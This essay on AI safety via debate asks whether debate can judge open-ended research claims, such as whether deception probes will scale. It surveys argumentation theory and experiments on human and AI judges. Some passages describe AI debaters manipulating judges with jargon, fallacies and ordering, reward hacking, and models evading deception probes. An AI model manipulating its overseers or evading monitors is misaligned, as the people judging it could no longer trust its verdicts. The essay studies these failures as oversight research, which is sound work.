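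People disagree about how much one objection should damage an argument. Refuting one premise defeats a deduction that needs all of its premises, but refuting one of several defeasible reasons for a conclusion only weakens the case. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015), a thesis, objects that arguing from several defeasible reasons puts too great a burden on the critic when the problem is serious and there is enough time. Irving and colleagues also want a single exposed flaw to be enough to lose a debate, because that lets a short debate stand for a large tree of arguments. But Bob's second step shows that Alice's evidence supports less than it seemed to, without exposing a flaw in her first step, which is still true.

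### Convergence and admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues suggest polling the judge during the debate. This would detect the problem in the exchange above, where her view changes four times, but it cannot detect an objection that nobody has raised. If Bob had not thought of the fourth step, the debate would have ended with a satisfied judge and the opposite verdict.

A debater can also win by proving that a question is too hard to settle in time. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of Alice, who does this in a game with a limit of 100 moves, and comments that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous".

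For this proof, Alice must show that she can force the game into a long line that affects the result. The existence of very long games is not enough. Researchers have constructed games of Go with over 10⁴⁷ moves, though professional games rarely last more than 400. The constructed games don't make Go positions undecidable in practice, because neither player has to enter them.

A smaller example by the same researchers shows the difference. One player wants a high final score and the other a low one, and they dispute whether best play leads to a score of at most 4. The debate allows only two moves. In one version, the low player can steer towards an ending worth 4 or 2, which proves the claim even though longer lines exist. In the other, the high player moves to a position where the low player must either end the game at 10 or enter a line that two moves cannot finish. Pleading ignorance then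 succeeds because the score under best play is 5, but nobody can establish this in two moves.

For the probes, the argument that "someone may yet think of a decisive objection" resembles the game of 10⁴⁷ moves, since such an objection is possible but may never matter. The rules of a board game show which long lines a player can force, but we have no such rules for telling which undiscovered objections a research claim will have to face. A judge who accepts the argument for one claim therefore has no reason to reject it for any other, so it would always win and debate would be useless.

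### How long a debate has to be

How much a short debate can miss depends on how many considerations matter. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a deliberately simple model. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole world, and each names an answer. They take turns revealing one feature at a time for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features.

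The judge knows how likely each possible world was before the debate. From the revealed features, she calculates f̂, the average value of f over the worlds that are still possible. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first one scores

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second scores the negative of this. Each therefore wants the judge's estimate to end up close to their own answer. The model leaves out lies about features, because the judge could check a disputed feature and punish the liar.

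A debate ends in the true answer if f depends on at most N features, since an honest debater can then reveal all of them without the opponent's help. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can reach 1, the largest possible, and for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds. Kovařík and Carey construct several kinds of question on which debate fails.

- **Unfair questions.** One side may need many more statements than the other. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, each has a 50% chance, and all ten do hold. In a debate of four rounds, Alice reveals four of them while Bob reveals irrelevant features. The judge gives the other six conditions a joint chance of 1/2⁶, or about 1.6%. Both debaters then do best to answer 1.6%, although the true answer is 100%.

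- **Unstable questions.** Suppose the answer is yes if an odd number of ten features equal 1 and no if an even number do. The judge thinks that each feature has only a 1% chance of being 1, but all ten are. Her probability for yes starts at 9%, and as the debaters reveal features it goes to 92%, 7% and 93%. She becomes slightly more confident each time, although her view keeps reversing. If each feature instead has a 50% chance of being 1, she stays at exactly 50% until she sees the last one.

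- **Distracting questions.** A dishonest debater may reveal a problem that looks serious but has an equally unlikely explanation. In a debate about the probes, Bob might report that one laboratory found them no better than chance. Alice then has to use a turn to explain that the laboratory had mixed up its labels. If the explanation takes three statements, each distraction costs her three turns.

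They also suggest that developers detect failure by running the debate in both orders and comparing the results, since the debater who argues second has an advantage in their model. If the judge's final estimates differ by δ under optimal play, the debate can be wrong by at least δ/2. But a small difference doesn't prove that the debate succeeded. In the last example with 50% chances, both orders can leave the judge at 50%, which is always wrong by 1/2.

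Debates do better when the pieces of evidence are independent, because each piece then multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the others. If the debaters also present their strongest evidence first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose Alice answered yes and Bob no, and after six of ten rounds the odds are 8 to 1 for yes. Bob's latest evidence reduced the odds by a factor of 1.5, and he has nothing stronger left. His four remaining turns can reduce them by a factor of at most 1.5⁴, or about 5, so the judge can already rule for Alice.

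Stopping early gives the same verdict as the full ten rounds, but that verdict may be wrong. If Bob has six more pieces of evidence of equal strength and Alice has none, the complete evidence favours "no". To limit this error, the judge must know how many relevant features there are. Kovařík and Carey prove another guarantee for questions in which each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. If the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, after 100 rounds the error is at most about a thousandth of the largest difference the features could make.

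The claim about the probes meets neither condition. The third step in the exchange matters only because of the second, so the two are not independent. Nobody knows how many considerations are relevant, and nobody has reason to think that those not yet raised matter less than those already raised.

### Arguments that attack one another

Kovařík and Carey mention an older theory of argument but set it aside, partly because it focuses on reasoning in which people may retract claims, which is the kind the exchange about the probes requires. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which leave out the content of arguments and record only which arguments attack which others. A judge can then work out which arguments are reasonable to accept together.

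The most cautious answer is the grounded set. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds the arguments it defends, meaning those whose every attacker is attacked by an argument already in the set. This step repeats until there is nothing left to add.

In the exchange about the probes, each step attacks the one before it. Nothing attacks step 4, so it is in the grounded set. Step 4 attacks step 3, the only attacker of step 2, so step 2 is also in the set. Steps 1 and 3 are not, and Bob wins. Without step 4, the grounded set would contain steps 1 and 3, and Alice would win.

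Arguments can also attack each other in a circle. Consider three arguments:

- A: the probes worked in five models, so they will work in larger ones.
- B: larger models represent deception in new ways, so the old results show little.
- C: models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, so B is wrong.

In one example, B attacks A, and B and C attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. Other definitions are more permissive, and *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) lists the main ones. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends all of them. A preferred set is an admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set. A complete set is an admissible set that contains everything it defends. A stable set has no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it. This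 sense of "stable" is unrelated to the stability of a decomposition. In the example, {A, C} and {B} are both preferred and stable, so a judge can reasonably accept or reject A.

Researchers have worked out how hard it is to decide whether an argument belongs to at least one set of a given kind, or to every such set. The table combines standard results that Mailly and Rossit draw on, as do Andrews and San Mauro (2025) in *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)*. Each problem is among the hardest in its class.

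| Kind of set | Belongs to at least one | Belongs to all |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded (there is only one) | P | P |
| Complete | NP | P |
| Stable | NP | coNP |
| Preferred | NP | Π₂P |

The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and Π₂P corresponds to a two-move debate in which Bob moves first. The problems are easier when, as in the four-step exchange, no chain of attacks leads back to its starting point. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011) lists such frameworks among those a computer can handle in polynomial time.

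All these classes lie inside PSPACE, because a computer can test the possible sets one at a time, reusing the same memory. Theorem 1 therefore covers questions such as "Does A belong to every preferred set in this framework?" The debaters need a finite list of arguments and attacks, and the answer depends on that list.

### Lists that keep growing

A computer can also check whether a verdict is settled when more arguments may still appear, provided they come from a known finite list. Mailly and Rossit study this case. The verdict on a given argument is settled if no combination of the possible additions could change it. With 20 possible additions there are about a million combinations, but a computer can again try them one at a time. Mailly and Rossit's upper bounds on the complexity of this check range from coNP for the grounded set to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy for preferred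 sets, all within PSPACE.

The difficulty begins when the list is infinite. Andrews and San Mauro name science and law among the fields where reasoning is unbounded in this way, and they use infinite frameworks to study it. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, discuss the case where each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them all. A computer can then build the grounded set in stages. Every argument in the set appears at some stage, but the computer may search forever for an argument that isn't in it, and no program can recognise every such case. Deciding whether an argument belongs to the set is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. PSPACE contains only problems that a computer can decide, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

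Even the positive half of this result assumes too much for research. A program can confirm that an argument belongs to the set only because it has the complete list of attackers. Andrews and San Mauro describe a framework without such a list, in which argument m has an attacker only if program m eventually stops. Anyone can check there whether one argument attacks another, but no general method can tell whether an argument has an attacker. Research claims are similar. People can often tell whether a particular objection counts against a claim, but they can't list every objection in advance.

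If the exchange about the probes continued forever, with each step attacking the last, the grounded set would be empty. But the verdict would be yes if the exchange were stopped after an odd number of steps and no if it were stopped after an even number. According to Andrews and San Mauro, conclusions about an infinite framework can at best approach the correct ones over time. They show that for some frameworks without a limit on attackers, no finite computation can approximate the answer. Even when the conclusions converge, a funder cannot tell whether the current verdict is final.

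### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as two statements for each debater. This makes the debate a finite game, but in the exchange about the probes, the verdict then depends on who speaks first. If Alice speaks first, the debate ends with step 4 and the verdict is no. If Bob opens by saying that nobody has tested the probes at that scale, Alice's five results become the second statement, the debate ends with step 3, and the verdict is yes. The judge should report that the debate was inconclusive if running it in both orders produces different verdicts. Even if the verdicts agree, a longer debate might overturn them.

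A judge could instead end the debate when her verdict has stayed the same for several rounds. This rule fails on the question about odd and even numbers, where she stays at 50% until the last feature decides the answer. It also rewards debaters for wasting time. The debater who is ahead can make irrelevant statements until the debate ends, while the one who is behind can prolong it with distractions that briefly change the judge's mind.

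Counting only the losing debater's attempts would be better. The debate might end when that debater has failed three times in a row to change the verdict. This is close to the 2018 rule that a debate ends when one side resigns, but it doesn't depend on a debater being willing to give up. Suppose a decisive objection exists, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of finding it. After three failures, there is still a 51% chance that the debater has missed it (0.8³). Ten attempts reduce this to about 11%. But more attempts won't help if nobody can think of the objection yet, because each attempt then has no chance of finding it.

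Under a third rule, the debate ends when a debater proves that the question cannot be settled now. Following the idea of a settled verdict, Alice could prove this by naming two possible outcomes for an agreed list of open points, one that would make the judge say yes and one that would make the judge say no. For the grounded set, a computer can check both quickly. Bob can refute Alice's claim by showing that one of the outcomes is impossible or that both lead to the same verdict.

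In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), Daphne Odekerken describes systems she designed for the Netherlands Police. Her opening example is a man who paid for a tuba online, never received it and asks whether he has been scammed. A system of this kind gives a provisional answer, checks whether missing information could change it and identifies which information is worth seeking. It can stop once no missing information could change the answer. Mailly and Rossit report that a fast algorithm exists for a similar check. The algorithm is right whenever it marks a verdict as settled, but it misses some settled verdicts.

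Fraud reports suit this method because the police know in advance which facts could matter. For the probes, the funder and the debaters would have to agree on a list of such facts, and almost any realistic list will contain a result that could change the verdict, so the plea would nearly always succeed. To prevent this, the judge could accept the plea only if the debater names a test that someone can finish before the funding decision. After step 4, Bob might propose training 50 versions of a small model, selecting those that set off the fewest alarms, and checking whether they evade the probes. The judge would then have a reason to wait, and the debate could resume once the result is in.

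If no such test is available, the funder still has to decide. Courts handle the same problem by assigning a burden of persuasion. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) gives an example from Italian law, in which a doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she was not negligent. If it remains uncertain whether she followed the guidelines, she loses. A funder can likewise put the burden on supporters of the probes, so that an unresolved debate means no grant, or on critics, so that the grant is made unless they prove their case.

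The default outcome of an unresolved debate affects how the debaters argue. If the default is no grant, Bob can win without showing that the probes will fail. He only has to keep the question open, which he can do by raising a new doubt each time Alice answers the last one. If the default is to award the grant, Alice has the same advantage.

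## What experiments show about claims that are hard to check

Theory can show how a debate might go wrong, but experiments are needed to measure how often judges reach the right verdict. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023, nearly all on questions whose answers they already knew. Some of those answers are facts that anyone with the right text could look up, while others depend on expert judgement. Experiments become rarer as the questions get closer to open-ended research, and it becomes harder to say what a correct verdict would be.

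### Hidden texts and known answers

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. The researchers could measure this because they had an answer key.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debates about a text that the debaters could read and the human judge could not. It compared debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were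 right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, again with weaker AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it consistently beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

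*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) narrowed the conditions further, reporting that a weak judge benefits only if the debater who criticises an answer has a usable advantage over the judge. Researchers have also begun to train models by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this leads to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task well) than ordinary training by an AI judge.

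### Claims that people already dispute

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many judges already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Experts had checked every claim against journal articles. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing for it and the other against. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them.

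Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. A final gap of 10.1 percentage points would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the sceptics' gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Consultancy was particularly harmful to mainstream judges, who were talked out of correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Each person judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 sessions with different judges would.

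The comparison also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. The published breakdown implies that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in about 37% when the consultant argued against it. If consultants argued for the truth 80% of the time and judges' accuracy in each case stayed the same, judges would be right in about 75% of consultancy sessions, a higher rate than with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if consultants argued for the truth about 70% of the time.

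Debate may still be better for training, even where a mostly honest consultant would give a funder more accurate answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment and proposes measuring how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. If a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A rough calculation from the COVID-19 results, using the share of judges persuaded as the probability, gives about 0.29 for consultancy and 0.85 for debate, so debate rewards honesty much more by this measure.

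Judges were overconfident under both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where 0 is perfect. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would have scored 0.21, so even after debate the judges' ratings scored worse than that constant figure.

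*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few judges would know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). For each of ten topics, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The study collected 507 human decisions, one per participant.

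| What the human judges saw | Correct before | Correct after | p, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 (against guessing) |
| A debate, with answers combined by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain from debate is large, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group. If some of its judges had guessed badly at first, they would tend to improve when asked again, whatever they read in between.

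Judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right here than in the COVID-19 experiment. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A funder could choose to act only on these high-confidence verdicts, but they made up just 27.6% of the total.

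The two studies had different results for AI judges. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debate, better than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

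Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Discussion among seven judges did, but only when the judges were different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges gave up a correct belief 16.5% of the time and a wrong belief only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up a correct belief 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This fits the earlier concern about shared errors, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

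### Arguments that persuade without being true

In a dispute about research, both sides often have the same evidence and interpret it differently. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, introducing logical fallacies, or arranging the argument so that early information would dominate.

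In this preregistered study, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over cases where that side was right and cases where it was wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

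The study covered only four stories. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so unselected manipulations would probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. But a debater rewarded for winning during training would also select manipulations, trying many more variations than the researchers did and keeping whatever worked.

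A second debater matters most when the judge has no firm view of her own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued with people, with no opposing debater. When people had little confidence in their first answer, the models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. The models were relatively less persuasive for falsehoods only when people were already confident of the truth. Confidence was a poor defence in general, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone judging whether an alignment agenda will scale has little reason to be confident at the start, so she would have to rely on the opposing debater to expose a false argument.

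### How people and AI systems judge research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the study closest to open-ended research claims, though it did not test debate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and hardware for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same failings.

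Some of the reviewers' most serious objections were about whether the evidence supported the conclusions. One agent tested a few signals inside a model that might reveal a change in its data, found that they did not work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Checking the agent's experiments one by one in a debate might have confirmed every reported result and still missed that the conclusion was unsupported.

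AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but listed the decisive ones among many minor ones. The agents gave all the criticisms similar weight and responded by adding caveats. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review systems never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the AI reviewers were accurate, because a reviewer who rejects everything would also have been right about both papers.

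The human verdicts have limits too. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Blind peer review avoids some of this bias but is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper had one correct decision, one committee was wrong in every disagreement, so their average error rate was at least about 12.5%. It was higher if they were also both wrong about some of the same papers.

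Some AI systems already use a form of debate to rank research ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that compares hypotheses in simulated scientific debates and rates them with the method used for chess players. Prompting the system to debate improved its rankings and made them depend less on the order in which it saw the hypotheses. The researchers note, however, that the system produces the ratings itself, with no independent check. They also asked experts to rank its output against that of three other AI systems on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but close to the 2.5 that each would average if all were equally good.

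Laboratory tests provided firmer evidence. Experts picked three drugs from the system's list of new candidates for treating a form of leukaemia, and one of them, KIRA6, clearly inhibited several lines of leukaemia cells. But nobody tested the hypotheses that had lost in the simulated debates, so the results cannot show whether the winning hypotheses were better than a random draw from the same list.

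*Debate as Reward* (2026) compares verdicts on research ideas with existing labels. Several copies of one model discuss an idea's method, novelty and assumptions before an evaluator decides whether to accept it. In the version chosen for training, every idea the system accepted had a positive label, but it accepted only 30% of the positively labeled ideas. This strictness may suit training, where a false reward can reinforce bad behavior, but a funder who used the same standard would turn down most of the ideas worth supporting.

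Other systems judge something easier than whether the research is right. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), AI reviewers identify weaknesses in a paper and an AI author challenges them. A weakness counts as valid if the paper's text supports it, and the system does not try to verify the scientific claims. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence that an AI judge can evaluate research. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that language models' scores for articles correlate with experts' even when the models are given only titles and abstracts, which are not enough to evaluate an article.

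### The validation problem

Experimenters measure a judge's accuracy by comparing her verdicts with correct answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight. Experimenters therefore use questions that are difficult for the judge but not for themselves, and hope the results also hold for questions that nobody can answer yet.

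In the experiments above, human judges were right 88% of the time on hidden texts, 70% on COVID-19 claims and 58% on unfamiliar science. The experiments used different debaters, judges and ways of choosing questions, so we can't tell from these figures how accuracy changes as questions become harder to check.

The need for an answer key also affects which questions researchers include. Rahman and colleagues selected claims that reliable sources could verify and avoided those whose answers might change with time. This made sense for their purpose, but it excludes almost every claim about the future of a research agenda. Choosing questions with established answers also makes the honest debater's task easier, because somebody has usually already found convincing evidence that the debater can cite.

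Debaters may also win because they believe what they are saying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the study of subjective questions, found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Suppose that debaters arguing for what the model believes win 75% of the time, whether or not the belief is true. If the model's beliefs are right on 90% of the test questions, the true side wins 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%, or 70% of the debates. Researchers might conclude that debate favours the truth, but on research questions where the model's beliefs are right only half the time, the true side would win only 50% of the debates.

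Experimenters could detect this effect by asking the model for its answer before the debate, then separately analysing the questions it got wrong. If the true side still wins those debates, the debate must be adding something to what the model already believed.

### Forecasts that resolve later

Developers could run debates on forecasts with set dates, like the one about the probes, record the judge's probability each time, and score it once the result is known.

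Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a cooperative version of this test. Groups of three language models predicted the outcomes of 202 questions from a forecasting tournament, then read one another's reasoning and revised their predictions. The questions covered politics, economics, technology and science, and all had resolved after the models' training ended. The predictions were scored by log loss, a penalty that grows sharply for confident mistakes. When the three models were different and had the same background information, their average log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481 after revision (p = 0.017). It did not improve when the group was three copies of the same model.

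The gain is small, and the study tested four arrangements without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would raise the p-value to about 0.07. The models also did not argue for assigned sides or try to convince a judge, so the result is only weak evidence about whether competition between debaters favours the truth.

A forecasting test should also compare the judge with a forecaster who always predicts the average. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that such a forecaster can score well while ignoring the details of each question. Suppose one research method in five still works at a larger scale. Someone who says 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If debate brought the judge's score to 0.18, she would seem well informed but would do worse than the person who always says 20%.

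If a judge is right 60% of the time, the test would need about 200 independent yes-or-no questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference from guessing. Forecasts for the next few months could supply that many questions, but claims about whole research agendas could not, because there are few agendas and they take years to succeed or fail.

If a funder uses debate verdicts to make decisions and supports only the agendas that win, the losing agendas may never produce results, and nobody will learn whether any of them would have worked. The funder could prevent this by also supporting a few losing agendas chosen at random.

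### Past research judged without hindsight

The outcomes of past research agendas are already known, so researchers could test debate on them without waiting. The debaters and judge would see only what people knew at the time.

Researchers have run versions of this test without debate. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model can predict which of two research ideas performed better on a set of benchmarks. It uses 1,585 pairs published after the training cut-off of the underlying model, GPT-4.1. In language processing, a specially trained version of the model that could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time, well ahead of the 25 human experts the study recruited. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides a larger set of 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

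These collections could support a debate experiment with little change. Two debaters would each defend one idea, and researchers could compare the judge's accuracy after the debate with her accuracy after reading only the two descriptions. A positive result would show that debate helps predict which method scores higher on a known benchmark, but not that it can tell whether an agenda is worth pursuing, because the benchmark already defines success and the collections leave out unpublished ideas.

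Researchers can also avoid hindsight by testing a system on unpublished findings. Gottweis and colleagues asked their system how certain mobile genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Another team had found the answer but not yet published it, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. The result is striking, but it is a single case, and it doesn't show how much of the success came from the simulated debates rather than the underlying model.

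Testing whole agendas would be harder. A model trained before 2022 would have no data on how that year's agendas turned out, but it would be much weaker than current models. A current model's training data would include many of the outcomes, and an expert judge might also know them. The outcomes of recent agendas would be less widely known to debaters and judges, but those agendas have also had less time to succeed or fail. Someone would still have to decide whether each agenda had succeeded, and experts might disagree even years later.

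### Agreement between independent debates

Researchers can also test debate on claims with no known answer by holding several debates on the same claim, with different debaters and judges, and comparing the verdicts. As with the two NeurIPS committees, frequent disagreement would prove that many verdicts were wrong, if each claim has a right answer.

Agreement between debates is harder to interpret. If two independent debates are each right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree much more often than that, they may be more accurate, or they may share a bias. Ten debates between copies of one model could all favour an agenda because the model learned from papers by the agenda's supporters.

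Existing systems run repeated comparisons. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) describes a system that can hold several debates at once about whether a summary is faithful to its source and take a majority vote. In *ResearchBench* (2025), language models compare the hypothesis of a published paper with alternatives, and see each pair twice in opposite orders. Many models switched their choice so often when the order changed that their accuracy was close to 50%. Swapping the order can show that a judge is unreliable even when the right answer is unknown.

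Developers could use Liu and colleagues' method for the same purpose. They could take a debate about the deception probes, rewrite one side's speeches with more jargon but the same evidence, and show the two versions to different judges. If that side won more often with the added jargon, the judges would be responding to style. Developers could run this test without knowing whether the probes will work. Liu and colleagues have run it on detective stories, but nobody appears to have run it on debates about research agendas.

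## What debate can still deliver for research decisions

Until someone tests debate on whole research agendas, a research manager who wants to use it should look for smaller tasks where more of the theorem's assumptions hold. Debate can expose a checkable error, rank two options, establish what follows from agreed premises, or turn a disagreement into an experiment. It can also act as a strict filter that rejects many true claims but accepts few false ones. The manager still has to check something in each of these uses.

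### Exposing a checkable error

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and its first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob answers that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge knows hardly any of the terms, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns a single inference. For example, both may accept three statements about some unfamiliar kind of object and disagree only about whether a fourth follows. Someone with basic mathematical training can check that without knowing what the objects are. If Alice loses this point, she can't move on to another lemma, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

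Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, since we don't know how well people can check reasoning about words they don't understand. Research reports often contain errors that are easier to check, such as a miscopied number or a program that does not do what the methods section describes. A debater can defeat an argument by showing that one statement it depends on is false, without needing a complete list of considerations or a theory of how models will develop.

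This use works only if the opponent can find the error and the judge can recognise it. A failed search is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose half of all reports contain a serious error and the opponent finds 60% of these errors. If the opponent finds nothing in a report, the chance that it contains a serious error falls only from 50% to about 29%.

### Ranking two options

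In the holiday question, the judge only has to rank the two places that Alice and Bob name. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification, in which a person combines the answers to sub-questions, takes more steps. With 1,024 possible destinations, the person could compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, for ten rounds in total. A debate needs two statements however long the list, because Bob does the searching.

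Two statements are enough only if the judge ranks every pair correctly, and her errors do more harm when the list is long because Bob can search it for an option she wrongly prefers. Suppose she ranks any pair correctly 90% of the time, even after hearing the arguments, and her errors on different pairs are independent. With two research agendas, Alice wins 90% of the time if she names the better one. With five, the best agenda beats all four rivals only about 66% of the time. With 100, Bob can almost always find an inferior agenda that the judge prefers to the best one. Real judges probably make fewer errors when one option is far better, so the winner might still be a good agenda, but debate suits a shortlist better than an open search.

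The judge also needs a single criterion, because it is hard to compare a modest tool soon with a better one much later. Debate can't determine which of these matters more to the manager, but once she has chosen a criterion, the debaters can argue about which agenda meets it better.

### Verdicts that depend on premises

A judge who can't tell whether premises are true may still be able to tell what they imply. Suppose Alice argues that the probes will work in a much larger model if three premises hold: the features they read persist, the model uses those features whenever it deceives, and training does not teach it to hide them. A debate can examine whether these premises are enough to support her conclusion. If they are, the manager has a list of things to watch, and she can ask a different specialist about each.

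She can also put a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion. If each of the three premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. If she doesn't know whether they are independent, she can still say that the chance is at least 40%, because the chance that at least one is false is at most 60%, the sum of three 20% chances.

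This reasoning assumes that terms keep the same meaning throughout. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater might define one term differently in different sub-claims. If the meaning of "deception" shifts between Alice's premises, they may all be true while the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not, and a judge who sees only the last disputed statement will miss it. To give a conditional verdict, the judge should read all the premises together.

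### A filter that rejects too much

Some protocols remain sound when they lose completeness. For example, Buhl and colleagues expect prover-estimator debate to give no answer to a question whose argument lacks stability. They regard the protocol as safe for every question but useful only for those with stable arguments.

A manager can use such a protocol as a filter if she treats acceptance as much stronger evidence than rejection. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true, and the filter accepts 30% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. On average, it accepts six true claims and 1.6 false ones, so about 79% of the claims it accepts are true. About 15% of the claims it rejects are true, compared with 20% of all 100 claims, so in this example a rejection is very weak evidence that a claim is false.

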